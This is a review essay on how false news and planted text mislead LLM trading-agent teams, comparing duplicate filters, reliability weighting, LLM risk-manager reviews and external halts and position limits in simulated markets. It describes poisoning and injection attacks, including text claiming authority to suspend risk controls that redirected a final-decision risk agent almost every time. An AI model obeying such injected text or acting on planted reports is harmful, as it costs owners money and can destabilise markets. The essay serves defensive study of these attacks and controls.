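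Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note, accepting 0% of claims. Three copies of one story should count as one report, and the model accepted 64% of claims when it saw one report. The note made it trust the story less than if the copies had never existed. Metales and colleagues found that the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones in every condition, so the note made the model more cautious without helping it tell true stories from false ones.

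### Counting sources instead of pages

The natural fix is to filter out the copies, keeping one report from each group. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Without the filter, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims, depending on the attack. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by rewritten copies and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by similar amounts, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

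Unlike most of the experiments on trading teams, this one tested true claims as well as false ones, and the filter clearly improved phi4's ability to distinguish them. But because the filter detects copying, it also reduces a true exclusive reprinted by fifty newspapers to one report, which a cautious model may then reject.

Rewriting is the filter's main weakness. Comparing runs of words caught 92% of reprints with ordinary newspaper cuts but none of the 600 versions that three LLMs had reworded. The researchers added a second test, which checks how many of the people, places and organisations in a report are missing from an earlier similar one. Reporters who make their own enquiries usually add new names, which rewrites usually lack. This name test separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but established measures of text similarity did about as well. The name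 test also recognised only 17% of the real articles that drew on a shared source.

Giving a whole group one vote can also discard good evidence. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested the idea on agents instead of documents, giving each agent in a group of $n$ related agents a weight of about $1/n$. Of 13 agents answering general knowledge questions, the six built on Llama 3.2 were the least accurate. Combining this weighting with estimates of each agent's reliability raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000.

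Across 2,852 smaller panels, however, discounting helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish these cases without known answers. Discounting would also hurt with documents if five newspapers reprinted a correct agency report and two careless websites independently got it wrong. The correct answer would win five to two if every page counted, but lose two to one if the reprints counted as a single source.

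Another approach detects copying by looking for shared mistakes, since two sources are unlikely to make the same odd error independently. Berti-Equille notes that this approach, like accuracy estimates based on agreement, fails when the copies form the majority.

Some defences delete whole groups of similar documents as suspicious. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicates, clusters the remaining documents and prunes clusters that look coordinated. According to the paper, a few planted documents may form no visible cluster, and honest documents that agree closely may look like an attack. *CamoDocs* (2026) measured the effect of the second error in TrustRAG, an earlier clustering filter. On questions about fictional events, where the model had to rely on the retrieved documents, TrustRAG deleted 91% of those documents and cut accuracy from 29.1% to 5.8%, even though there was no attack. To prevent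 such losses, *PRA-RAG* (2026) sets a minimum accuracy that a defence must keep while reducing successful attacks.

### Weighting documents by reliability

A document's search rank or its publisher's record may indicate how much to trust it. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples documents in proportion to a reliability score, which may come from search rank, and its guarantee still holds with high probability when the number of corrupted documents is limited. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge et al., 2025) found in fact-checking tests that background information about media outlets helped models resolve conflicts between sources.

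Xiang and colleagues deliberately left such signals out of RobustRAG, reasoning that attackers can manipulate rankings and timestamps. Both positions are defensible because they concern different attackers. Reliability scores help against a new website that nobody trusts, but they may make things worse when a false story gets into a respected agency's feed, since every reprint then gets a high score. Labels in the text offer even weaker protection. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the transcript confirms that origin.

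It is better to ask where each document got its information, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls the "evidence root". Two newspapers that print the same press release share a root, while two reporters who interview different witnesses to one event do not. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies this idea in a system that raises its confidence in a claim only when a second chain of sources shares no upstream source with the first. In control tests where the chains had a common origin, the system did not raise its confidence.

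That rule needs a trustworthy record of origins, and ordinary web pages often don't supply one. Even a complete record of copying would miss outlets that agree on a false story and each write it up separately. A program that compares texts can't tell such reports from independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues call this collusion and leave it unsolved.

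## Risk managers that are themselves language models

Designers who can't determine where a story came from often rely on a final review of the trade. If the risk manager doing that review is another LLM that reads only what earlier agents wrote, it may receive a false report presented as established fact.

### What the risk team reads

In TradingAgents, the design behind the Apple log, the three risk agents start from the trader's decision and the report that explains it. Xiao and colleagues also let agents look up the analysts' reports in a shared record. A facilitator agent guides the risk agents through a set number of rounds of discussion about the trade. The risk agents only advise the fund manager, another LLM, which reads the discussion, decides what to adjust and approves the trade.

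Like a real risk department, the team is supposed to assess volatility and liquidity, keep the portfolio within set limits and propose stop-loss orders, which sell a share once its price falls to a chosen level. The risk agents in the Apple log did little of this. None of them mentioned the number of shares already held, the available cash or the size of the purchase. They mostly argued about whether Apple was a good investment, which the two researchers had already debated. The neutral agent suggested stop-loss orders and buying in stages. In its "Buy" decision, the fund manager also mentioned stop-loss orders, but gave no price for them and no amount to buy.

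The risk agents also looked nothing up. Every agent can in principle call tools, but in the log only the four analysts did. The aggressive agent cited peaks in social media sentiment on 11 and 15 November as signs of good news. But the social media analyst had found no significant Reddit posts, and the peaks came from a data vendor's sentiment score, which apparently rested on three items for 11 November and two for 15 November. The analyst's report left out these counts, so the risk agents would have had to fetch the data again to learn how little evidence there was.

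If they had fetched the data again, it might have come from the same vendor. By default, the software that Xiao and colleagues released takes both news and company accounts from one vendor, Alpha Vantage, although users can change this. If that vendor's data were corrupted, the news analyst and the accounts analyst could both be wrong, and a reviewer comparing their reports might find that they agreed.

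Some designs give the reviewer its own evidence. FinAgent Orchestration's *Risk Agent* reads market data and the current portfolio, and can reject a trading signal. Ordinary code calculates standard measures such as volatility, while an LLM can choose further tools for unusual situations. The agent can check whether a price has moved, but it would need another kind of source to check a report that a chief executive has been arrested.

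### Exposure checks and truth checks

In an exposure check, the reviewer uses the current holdings, their prices and a limit to decide whether a position is too large for the account. In a truth check, the reviewer needs evidence about the reported event to decide whether it happened. A purchase worth 2% of the account will pass almost any exposure check even if it is based on a forged earnings report, while one that puts 60% of the account into one share may fail even if the report is true.

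Exposure checks can limit the damage from false good news, because the attacker wants the team to buy, but they do much less against false bad news. When Wang and Saxena showed three models a fake headline, each model sold its whole position. Selling shares you own reduces exposure, so a reviewer that checked only for oversized positions would have approved all three sales. A daily limit on how much the team can sell would have slowed these sales, but it would also slow a sale after a true report.

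A reviewer also needs to see the portfolio to check its exposure. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents using three different models traded options with and without a description of their current holdings. Hiding the holdings raised the average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak to a later low) from 4.4% to 12.4%. Drawdown rose for all three models, but the effects on returns were not statistically significant, so an owner who looked only at returns could have missed the increase in risk.

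For truth checks, the difficulty is more basic. Let $E$ be the event, $R$ the reports and $V$ the reviewer's verdict. If the reviewer has no information about the event except the reports, then

$$P(E\mid R,V)=P(E\mid R)$$

The reviewer's approval therefore gives no new information to someone who interprets the reports perfectly. This kind of risk manager is like an extra juror in Dietrich and List's model, judging the same evidence as the others.

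The risk manager often has less information than the analyst did. The analyst received the original item, with its outlet, date and wording. By the time the trade reaches the risk manager, "one website reports that the chief executive has been arrested" may have become "given the chief executive's arrest". The risk manager then receives the arrest as background to the trade and may never check whether it happened.

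### What a reviewer can do with the same reports

As in a debate, a second model can still help by catching a contradiction that the first missed. If a false story says that a share has fallen sharply but the price report shows no fall, the risk manager can flag the conflict without another source.

The Apple log contained two contradictions of this kind, and the reviewers missed both. The price analyst reported low volatility based on one indicator and rising volatility based on another. The aggressive agent cited both indicators, and none of the risk agents pointed out the conflict. The fund manager then praised Apple's "consistent earnings growth", although the accounts analyst had reported quarterly earnings per share 34% below the previous year's. One log isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers miss contradictions, but they could have spotted both of these without outside knowledge.

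The roles may be part of the reason, because an aggressive, a cautious and a neutral agent differ in how much risk they will accept, but all three can take the same false premise for granted. A reviewer asked to list the claims behind a trade, and the source of each, would have more reason to question them. Wang and Saxena's chain included a risk evaluator and resisted false news better than a single agent, but they didn't test how much the evaluator contributed.

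A risk manager can also demand more evidence before it approves a large trade. A second source with a separate origin would add information that $R$ lacks, so the equation would no longer apply. TradingAgents has no obvious route for such a request, because its risk agents send feedback to the trader and no step in the workflow sends an analyst back to confirm a story. If the rule covered only large trades, an attacker could still profit from many small ones.

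The remaining option is to shrink the position. Suppose a share $q$ of striking reports is false. A trade that uses a share $w$ of the account gains $g$ on the amount invested if the report is true and loses $l$ if it is false. The average result, as a share of the account, is

$$w\,\bigl[(1-q)\,g-q\,l\bigr]$$

A trade might use 20% of the account, gaining 5% if the report behind it is true and losing 10% if it is false. If one report in five is false, the trade earns 0.4% of the account on average, and a false report costs 2%. If the risk manager halves the trade, a false report costs 1%, but the average gain also falls to 0.2%, because the average return on the money traded is still 2%. If more than a third of such reports were false, the trade would lose money on average at any size.

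That can still be worthwhile for an owner who couldn't survive the larger loss. But halving every trade that follows striking news is only caution, since it shrinks trades based on true reports as much as those based on false ones.

### Tests that remove the risk module

The direct way to measure a risk manager's contribution is to remove it and run the system again. An early example is FinCon (Yu et al., 2024), in which a manager agent sat above several analysts. A risk component monitored the account for unusually bad losses and prompted the manager to trade more cautiously when they occurred. Between rounds of training, it also compared results and revised the manager's investment beliefs. Yu and colleagues removed these two parts in turn and compared returns, Sharpe ratios and drawdowns. Both parts respond to profits and losses, so they would usually react to a false report only after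 it had caused a loss.

Later tests used the same measures. In *SwingGuard* (2026), a team traded Bitcoin and Ether with a cap on its exposure. Removing a risk controller that reviewed finished strategies lowered the return from 35.0% to 23.0% and raised the maximum drawdown from 8.6% to 14.2%. The effect is large, but the test can't show much about what the controller would do when an analyst is misled, because removing the analyst team from the full system lowered its return by only 1.2 points.

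Risk modules don't always raise returns. In *TradingGroup* (2025), removing the risk module produced the highest return on Netflix shares of any version tested, but it lowered returns on the other four stocks and led to a 14.4% loss on Tesla. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that switching off a risk gate in a synthetic market raised the average return, while the average number of rejected orders per run rose from 22 to 62. Capping any position at 20% gave about half the return of a 50% cap, with a smaller drawdown. Returns are a poor measure of protection because whether a limit raises them depends on how prices move afterward.

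*ContestTrade* (2025) comes closest to testing a check for false evidence. Its LLM judge assesses the evidence behind proposed trades. Without the judge, the Sharpe ratio fell from 3.12 to 2.57 and the maximum drawdown rose from 12.4% to 13.5%. The judge seems to have improved trade selection, but portfolio results can't show whether it did so by rejecting false evidence or by rejecting weak investment ideas based on sound evidence.

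The evidence that risk agents help is weaker for TradingAgents itself. Xiao and colleagues credit the risk agents' debates with keeping the maximum drawdown to no more than 2%, but they never ran the system without those agents, and no independent study appears to have done so either. They also report a drawdown of 2.11% for Amazon, which is above that limit. On each of the three shares they report, at least one simple trading rule had a smaller drawdown than TradingAgents. The test lasted three months, and Xiao and colleagues attribute its exceptionally high Sharpe ratios to how few setbacks there were in that period.

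Short tests are also a problem elsewhere in financial LLM research. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that found some of this research relied on short periods of rising prices or on test data that had leaked into training. In a rising market, a risk manager that blocks purchases will look costly whether or not the reports behind those purchases were true.

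A well-argued review isn't necessarily useful, either. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) compared scores for a risk agent's reasoning with the results of 70 trading runs and found no sign that better reasoning led to better trading. The scores' correlation with the Sharpe ratio was 0.008, although 70 runs are too few to rule out a true correlation of about 0.2.

Anyone relying on a published risk agent should also check that the released code includes it. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven trading designs and found that QuantAgent's lacked the risk agent described in its paper.

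### Attacks on the trader and on the risk manager

These component tests measured returns, drawdowns or the handling of orders, but not how often the risk manager blocked trades that were based on planted information. A separate experiment in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* comes closer to measuring this. It used a pipeline modelled on TradingAgents, in which the risk manager made the final decision. The trader and risk manager ran on GPT-4.1, and the test covered the same five assets and 61 trading days as the experiment on team layouts.

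The researchers attacked one role at a time. They corrupted the analysts' news or social media, as in the layout experiment. For the other roles, they tampered with the agent's instructions or input. As before, they counted an attack as successful only when the decision moved to the attacker's target.

| Role attacked | Success towards SELL (%) | Success towards BUY (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News analyst | 21.8 | 19.1 |
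| Social media analyst | 29.8 | 24.0 |
| Researcher | 41.9 | 53.3 |
| Trader | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| Risk manager | 95.5 | 98.9 |

The experiment doesn't compare the same attack with and without the risk manager, so it can't show how many bad proposals the review stopped. The intact risk manager may have stopped more than four fifths of the compromised trader's proposals. The researchers call such filtering a plausible explanation but say they did not isolate it.

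The trader's figures also come from a harder test. That attack had to reverse the team's normal decision, turning a purchase into a sale or a sale into a purchase, so the researchers left out days when the team would have held. This left 122 days for the attack towards SELL and 80 for the attack towards BUY. Attacks on the other roles could also succeed by turning a hold into a trade, which is a smaller change.

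This measure leaves out partial damage, such as a hold in place of a normal purchase, so the 18.0% and 13.8% are only the shares of decisions that the attack fully reversed. To measure the risk manager's contribution, the researchers would need to record the trader's proposals and compare them with the final decisions on both attacked and ordinary days.

Even if the risk manager did catch many of these proposals, proposals based on false news would be harder to catch. The attack on the trader left the analysts' evidence intact, so a careful reader could notice that a proposal to sell contradicted mostly favourable reports. When the news itself is false, the proposal may be consistent with the reports.

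About a fifth of the poisoned-news attacks succeeded even though the same risk manager was intact. That rate was not statistically distinguishable from the rate for the trader. Increasing the share of false articles from 10% to 80% raised the success rate of attacks pushing towards BUY from 19.1% to 30.6%. When a compromised researcher agent argued for the attacker's preferred trade, the attack succeeded about half the time, again with the risk manager intact. These results show that false evidence and persuasive arguments can get past an intact LLM reviewer, but the attacks differ too much to rank the roles by vulnerability.

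The researchers are equally careful about the very high rates for the risk manager. In that attack, the attacker could alter what the agent received, used text that claimed the authority to suspend risk controls, and had reached the agent that made the final decision. Any agent making the final decision might have failed in the same way. To show that the risk manager role was responsible, the researchers would have had to attack a risk manager that didn't make the final decision, or let another agent make it and attack that one.

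They conclude that it is dangerous for one agent to both enforce the safety rules and make the final decision with no further check. If the jobs were separated so that the risk manager could only approve or block trades, a compromised risk manager could still let a bad trade through or stop a good one, but it couldn't turn a proposed sale into a purchase.

The attacks often succeeded, but the average loss was small. The researchers estimated how much the value of a simulated $100,000 account would have changed if the attacked decision had replaced the original one for a single day. Attacks on the risk manager changed 97.2% of decisions overall, but a typical successful attack left the account's position unchanged and lost no money. The average loss was $43 per attempt. An attack that lasted for weeks could do more damage than this one-day estimate suggests.

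### Fake news and a fixed procedure

A team can also limit the damage by following a fixed procedure. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared an adaptive agent, which chose its own tools and actions, with one that always went through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 large American companies over one October, with no trading fees. The researchers added invented stories about crises and breakthroughs to the agents' news and social media, but left the prices unchanged.

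| | Return (%) | Maximum drawdown (%) | Average share of capital invested (%) | Largest single position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.81 | 2.33 | 74.58 | 39.17 |
| Adaptive, real news added | 11.59 | 4.67 | 84.25 | 79.66 |
| Adaptive, fake news | 5.26 | 4.92 | 68.84 | 77.13 |
| Fixed procedure, no attack (two runs) | 0.91 / 0.99 | 1.59 / 1.53 | 20.78 / 24.03 | 19.24 / 16.13 |
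| Fixed procedure, fake news | 5.83 | 0.99 | 26.94 | 19.24 |

Yan and colleagues describe the fixed agent's 5.83% return under fake news as close to the clean baseline. That baseline appears to be the adaptive agent's 7.81%. Their fake news comparison includes no clean run of the fixed agent, so it doesn't measure how much the fake news changed that agent's return. In their other experiments, the fixed agent's clean runs returned 0.91% and 0.99%, about a sixth of what it earned with fake news, but a single month is too short to conclude that the fake news helped.

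The exposure figures support the narrower claim that the procedure limited how much harm a false story could do through any one purchase. With or without fake news, the fixed agent invested only about a quarter of its capital and put less than a fifth of the account into any one share. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the low exposure came from the agent's structure and that its decisions still followed the false stories. Nothing in the results suggests that the procedure helped the agent tell true stories from false ones.

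Fake news more than halved the adaptive agent's return compared with real news. It didn't cause the agent's concentrated positions, since the largest was already 79.66% of the account with real news. The agent bet heavily on shares with favourable news, and when the stories were false, some of those bets were presumably on the wrong shares.

An agent can also look steady under attack because it hardly responds to its inputs. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models under four increasingly severe manipulations of cryptocurrency market data. Seven scored about 33 throughout, varying by less than one point. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to fixed strategies that didn't adapt to the market. Such an agent would be just as slow to react to a real change in the market.

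A fixed procedure can also fail badly when the false input concerns the agent's own account. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues told the fixed agent at every step that it still held shares in one company, whatever it had actually sold, and the agent kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, so each unnecessary sale increased the agent's bet against a rising market. It lost about 61% of its money in the month. A risk manager reading the same false record would have seen the agent reducing a position and would have had no reason to object after checking its exposure.

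## Limits and halts enforced outside the model

The fixed-procedure agent that lost 61% of its money was acting on a false record of its holdings. The broker's record would have shown the true position, and an ordinary program reading that record could have blocked the next sale without judging any text. Such a program might cap position sizes, place stop-loss orders, or impose a halt, which blocks new orders but leaves existing holdings alone.

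Regulators already require controls like these for conventional automated trading. In the United States, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. A European Union rule requires algorithmic traders to keep a switch that can cancel their unexecuted orders. Such controls failed at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in August 2012, when old code reactivated on one of its servers turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million orders on the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, although nobody had attacked it. But a credit limit won't stop a private investor's agent from selling shares the investor already owns, so the agent needs limits of its own.

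### What 15 published designs leave out

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading designs against a checklist of controls. No paper described a halt that works without calling the model. TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration, so a halt that waits for the model could come too late.

A paper may leave out a control that the software contains, so the audit also covered the code of the seven designs that released it. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the LLM. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss is a number that the model writes into its report. QuantAgent's released code lacks its risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

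The ratings for code and paper agreed on only 39 of 63 items. The code scored better on 21 items and worse on three, all QuantAgent's. Ten of the 21 were better because none of the releases can send an order to a broker, so a hijacked agent could do less harm. This also makes the missing limits less surprising, because a program that only prints decisions has no orders to limit. A developer who connects one of these programs to a brokerage account would have to add the limits.

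The audit's code labels may be biased towards the paper ratings, because the LLM that assigned them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had those ratings in its prompt. Agreement falls to 31 items if partial evidence of a control counts as none.

### How three models traded on hoaxes

To find out what the missing limits might cost, Wang and Saxena first measured how gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash would trade a holding of 300 shares. Each model made 324 decisions under different price movements, half of them after reading an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was of all 300 shares. The forged Emulex press release made all three models sell every time.

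The models reacted differently to two other hoaxes, the Associated Press tweet about explosions at the White House and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions, usually citing a lack of confirmation. But it had sold on an accounting report with no source, so it did not apply that check reliably.

A test that uses famous hoaxes can make a model look much better at spotting false news than it would be with a new hoax, because the model may remember the famous ones. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96%.

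Wang and Saxena also tried a prompt that imitated a team, with summaries from analysts and a risk manager urging the trader to protect capital. DeepSeek and Luna still sold in most cases, and they conclude that a team responds as a single agent does if one LLM trader makes the final decision. This conclusion is too strong because the prompt only described a team. In their experiment with actual teams of agents, the aggregator layout cut the attack success rate from 75% to 9%.

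### Why 400 agents crash the market

The simulated market trades one share with a true value of $100 for an hour. Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at its own point in the cycle, buying or selling as often as the real model did in similar conditions. There are also value traders, who buy below $100 and sell above it. In symbols, the price moves each second according to

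$$P_{t+1}=P_t+\lambda_t\,\bigl[80\,(100-P_t)-s_t\bigr]+\varepsilon_t$$

where $s_t$ is the number of shares that agents and any other sellers sell, less what they buy, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation of about one cent. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100. The price impact $\lambda_t$ starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when prices swing, because real buyers tend to withdraw at such times.

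Steady selling lowers the price until the value traders buy as fast as the others sell. If the others sell $s$ shares a second, the price settles $s/80$ dollars below $100. Someone who sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by about $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

The 400 agents also hold 120,000 shares in total. A fake headline reaches about 373 of them, since one of the 15 rated designs doesn't read news. If those agents all sell at a steady rate over one four-minute cycle, they sell 112,000 shares, or 467 a second, and the price falls by about $5.80. That is enough for a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as any fall of 5%. The actual falls were deeper, about 9.6% on average, because each agent sells its 300 shares in a single order and some orders arrive close together.

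With 400 agents, the market crashed in all 50 runs, regardless of which of the three models made the decisions. With DeepSeek making the decisions, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 agents and 92% with 200. The value traders brought the price back within minutes of the crash, but the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings by selling near the bottom.

The agents can do damage without a false report, because they react in similar ways to a true price. In a separate test, another seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which alone lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the American flash crash of 2010. Adding 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions deepened the fall to 17.3%, because DeepSeek often sold when a falling price had put its position at a loss. With Gemini the fall was 10.8%, and with Luna it stayed at 9.2%, because Luna never traded on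 price changes alone.

### Halts that don't read the news

American exchanges pause trading in large stocks when prices move too fast. In the simulated version, the price had to stay within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stopped for five minutes if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. In the crash without a headline, the pause started about twice per run and, with 400 DeepSeek agents, reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

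Wang and Saxena tested two controls that an agent's owner or broker could add. One is a freeze that blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls within one minute by more than three times its standard deviation in a calm market. The other is a set of hard limits that cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Both controls use the broker's prices and need no input from the model. A third control lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

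| Average deepest fall (%), 400 DeepSeek agents | Fake headline | 120,000 shares sold by others | 220,000 shares sold by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Confirmation of headlines | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

*Results from Wang and Saxena.*

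Together, the freeze and hard limits prevented the headline crash and stopped the agents from deepening the others. Most of the effect came from the freeze, since adding the hard limits to it changed none of the averages in the table. With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because agents sold before they had lost anything. Agents started with 300 shares, so the 300-share cap could only block purchases, and doubling it changed the falls by at most 0.1 points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a position cap protects against false good news.

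Confirmation was the only control that limited the fall after the headline to 0.1%, but the simulation assumed that no second source would carry the false report. When confirmation failed for half of the 400 agents, as it might if another outlet copied the story, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and hard limits prevented all of those crashes.

The freeze responds to the agents' trades, so unlike a vote, it works even if no agent notices the error. One order for 300 shares moves a calm market by about 12 cents, so a few sales close together can trigger the freeze, whether the agents are selling because of a forged report, a genuine one or a falling price. The more agents act on the error at once, the sooner the freeze starts.

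### Why a stop-loss can make a crash worse

A stop-loss is also a fixed rule outside the model, but it sells when the halt would block sales. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt at a 3% loss with a stop-loss at the same level, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first forced sales pushed the price down to other agents' limits, and those agents' sales pushed it down further. The freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

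A stop-loss can still be useful for one account in a large market, but when many accounts have similar limits, the rule can cause them all to make the same mistake. A stop-loss can also spread the effect of a false story to traders who never read it. In the Emulex case, a shareholder with a stop-loss could have sold near the bottom because other traders believed the forgery.

The halt has a different drawback, which is that it doesn't limit the loss to 3%, because the owner still holds the shares and the price may keep falling. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. They conclude that a halt doesn't trap investors in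 a falling stock. That is fair for a single drop that ends within the hour, but if a company is slowly failing, the owner would need a person or another rule to decide when to sell.

### A cap on what one claim can move

A halt triggers only after a sharp price movement or a loss, so it may not trigger when a single agent buys a large company's shares on a false report. A cap on trade size applies immediately. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena gave their agent $20,000 of buying power, half of it borrowed, and false good news led it to put about $16,000 into one stock. They propose capping the fraction of a portfolio that a single unconfirmed news item can change, but they didn't test this. With a cap of 10% of buying power, the agent could trade only $2,000 on the false news.

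If the share falls 10% when the report is shown to be false, the cap reduces the loss from $1,600 to $200, or by seven eighths. The attack success rate stays the same, because the false report still changes the decision. The cap also reduces gains from true reports by the same proportion. If the report is correct and the share rises 5%, the agent earns $100 instead of $800.

Their proposal reduces this drawback by requiring stronger evidence for larger trades. The agent could trade $2,000 immediately and the rest after a separate source confirmed the report. If the news is true, the price may already have moved by the time the agent makes the rest of the trade. A fixed cap, however, would keep the agent from acting fully on even well-confirmed news.

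A cap on holdings alone, like an exposure check, would not stop a false arrest report from making the agent sell everything in the account, so the limit has to cover sales too. The program also has to identify which claim prompted each order, and an attacker who posted eight different claims could still get the agent to trade the full $16,000. A daily limit on all trades would prevent this without identifying the claims, but it would also restrict trades based on sound evidence.

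The same kind of cap might protect the simulated market. If each of the 373 agents that read the headline could sell only 30 of its 300 shares, they would sell about 47 shares a second and lower the price by roughly $0.60. But if the cap reset with every decision, they could keep selling at that rate for 40 minutes.

### Separate owners, one feed

Limits on one account protect its owner, but other agents may be reading the same false report. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, described earlier, all the LLM traders read the same misleading comments. Prices strayed further from the share's true value as LLM traders replaced traders that placed random orders.

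When LLM traders had accurate information about the share's value and no misleading comments, replacing more of the random traders with them brought prices closer to the true value. Acting alike therefore makes the market more accurate when the shared feed is sound and less accurate when it is false, much as it does for a panel of voters.

Using different models may not spread the risk much. Ross and colleagues compared seven models and found that the more capable ones traded more alike, even after accounting for their common response to mispricing. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs they analysed are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because they all come from the same seven models. In Wang and Saxena's study, a market with a mix of three models still crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400.

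Ross and colleagues didn't test halts. The misleading comments in their experiment appeared in every round, so a short halt would probably only have postponed the error. A halt is more useful when someone corrects the false report before trading resumes.

### From a simulated market to a real one

A simulation can show that a few plausible assumptions are enough to produce a crash, and that changing one of them prevents it. In all 14 variations of Wang and Saxena's market, the freeze and hard limits kept the average fall within 1.1 points of the fall without agents. When they replaced the recorded decisions with live calls to Luna in the minutes after the headline, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, so the crashes don't depend on replaying recorded answers.

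The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the market's depth and the agents' timing, so the figure of 400 means little outside this market. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported, but each agent would have to hold around $30,000 of the same share and follow the same model's decisions. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the original market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%.

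A less obvious assumption is that the value traders always know the share is worth $100, never believe the headline, and keep buying as the price falls. Real traders believed the Emulex release, and many buyers may withdraw during a panic, so a real crash could be deeper or last longer. But large investors might step in with more money than the simulation allows. Estimating how likely such a crash is would require the order book of a real share, which neither simulation used.

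The controls also restrict trading on ordinary days, and how much depends on the model. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini's own trades moved the price more. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so Gemini's agents could be kept from trading for up to 24 minutes of every hour. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced the average to 1.5 freezes for Gemini and 0.2 for DeepSeek. With the hard limits also in place, price falls still stayed within 1.5 points of those without agents.

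In these tests, every agent had the freeze and hard limits. An owner who adds them to only one account can stop that account from selling into a crash, but the other agents can still cause the crash.
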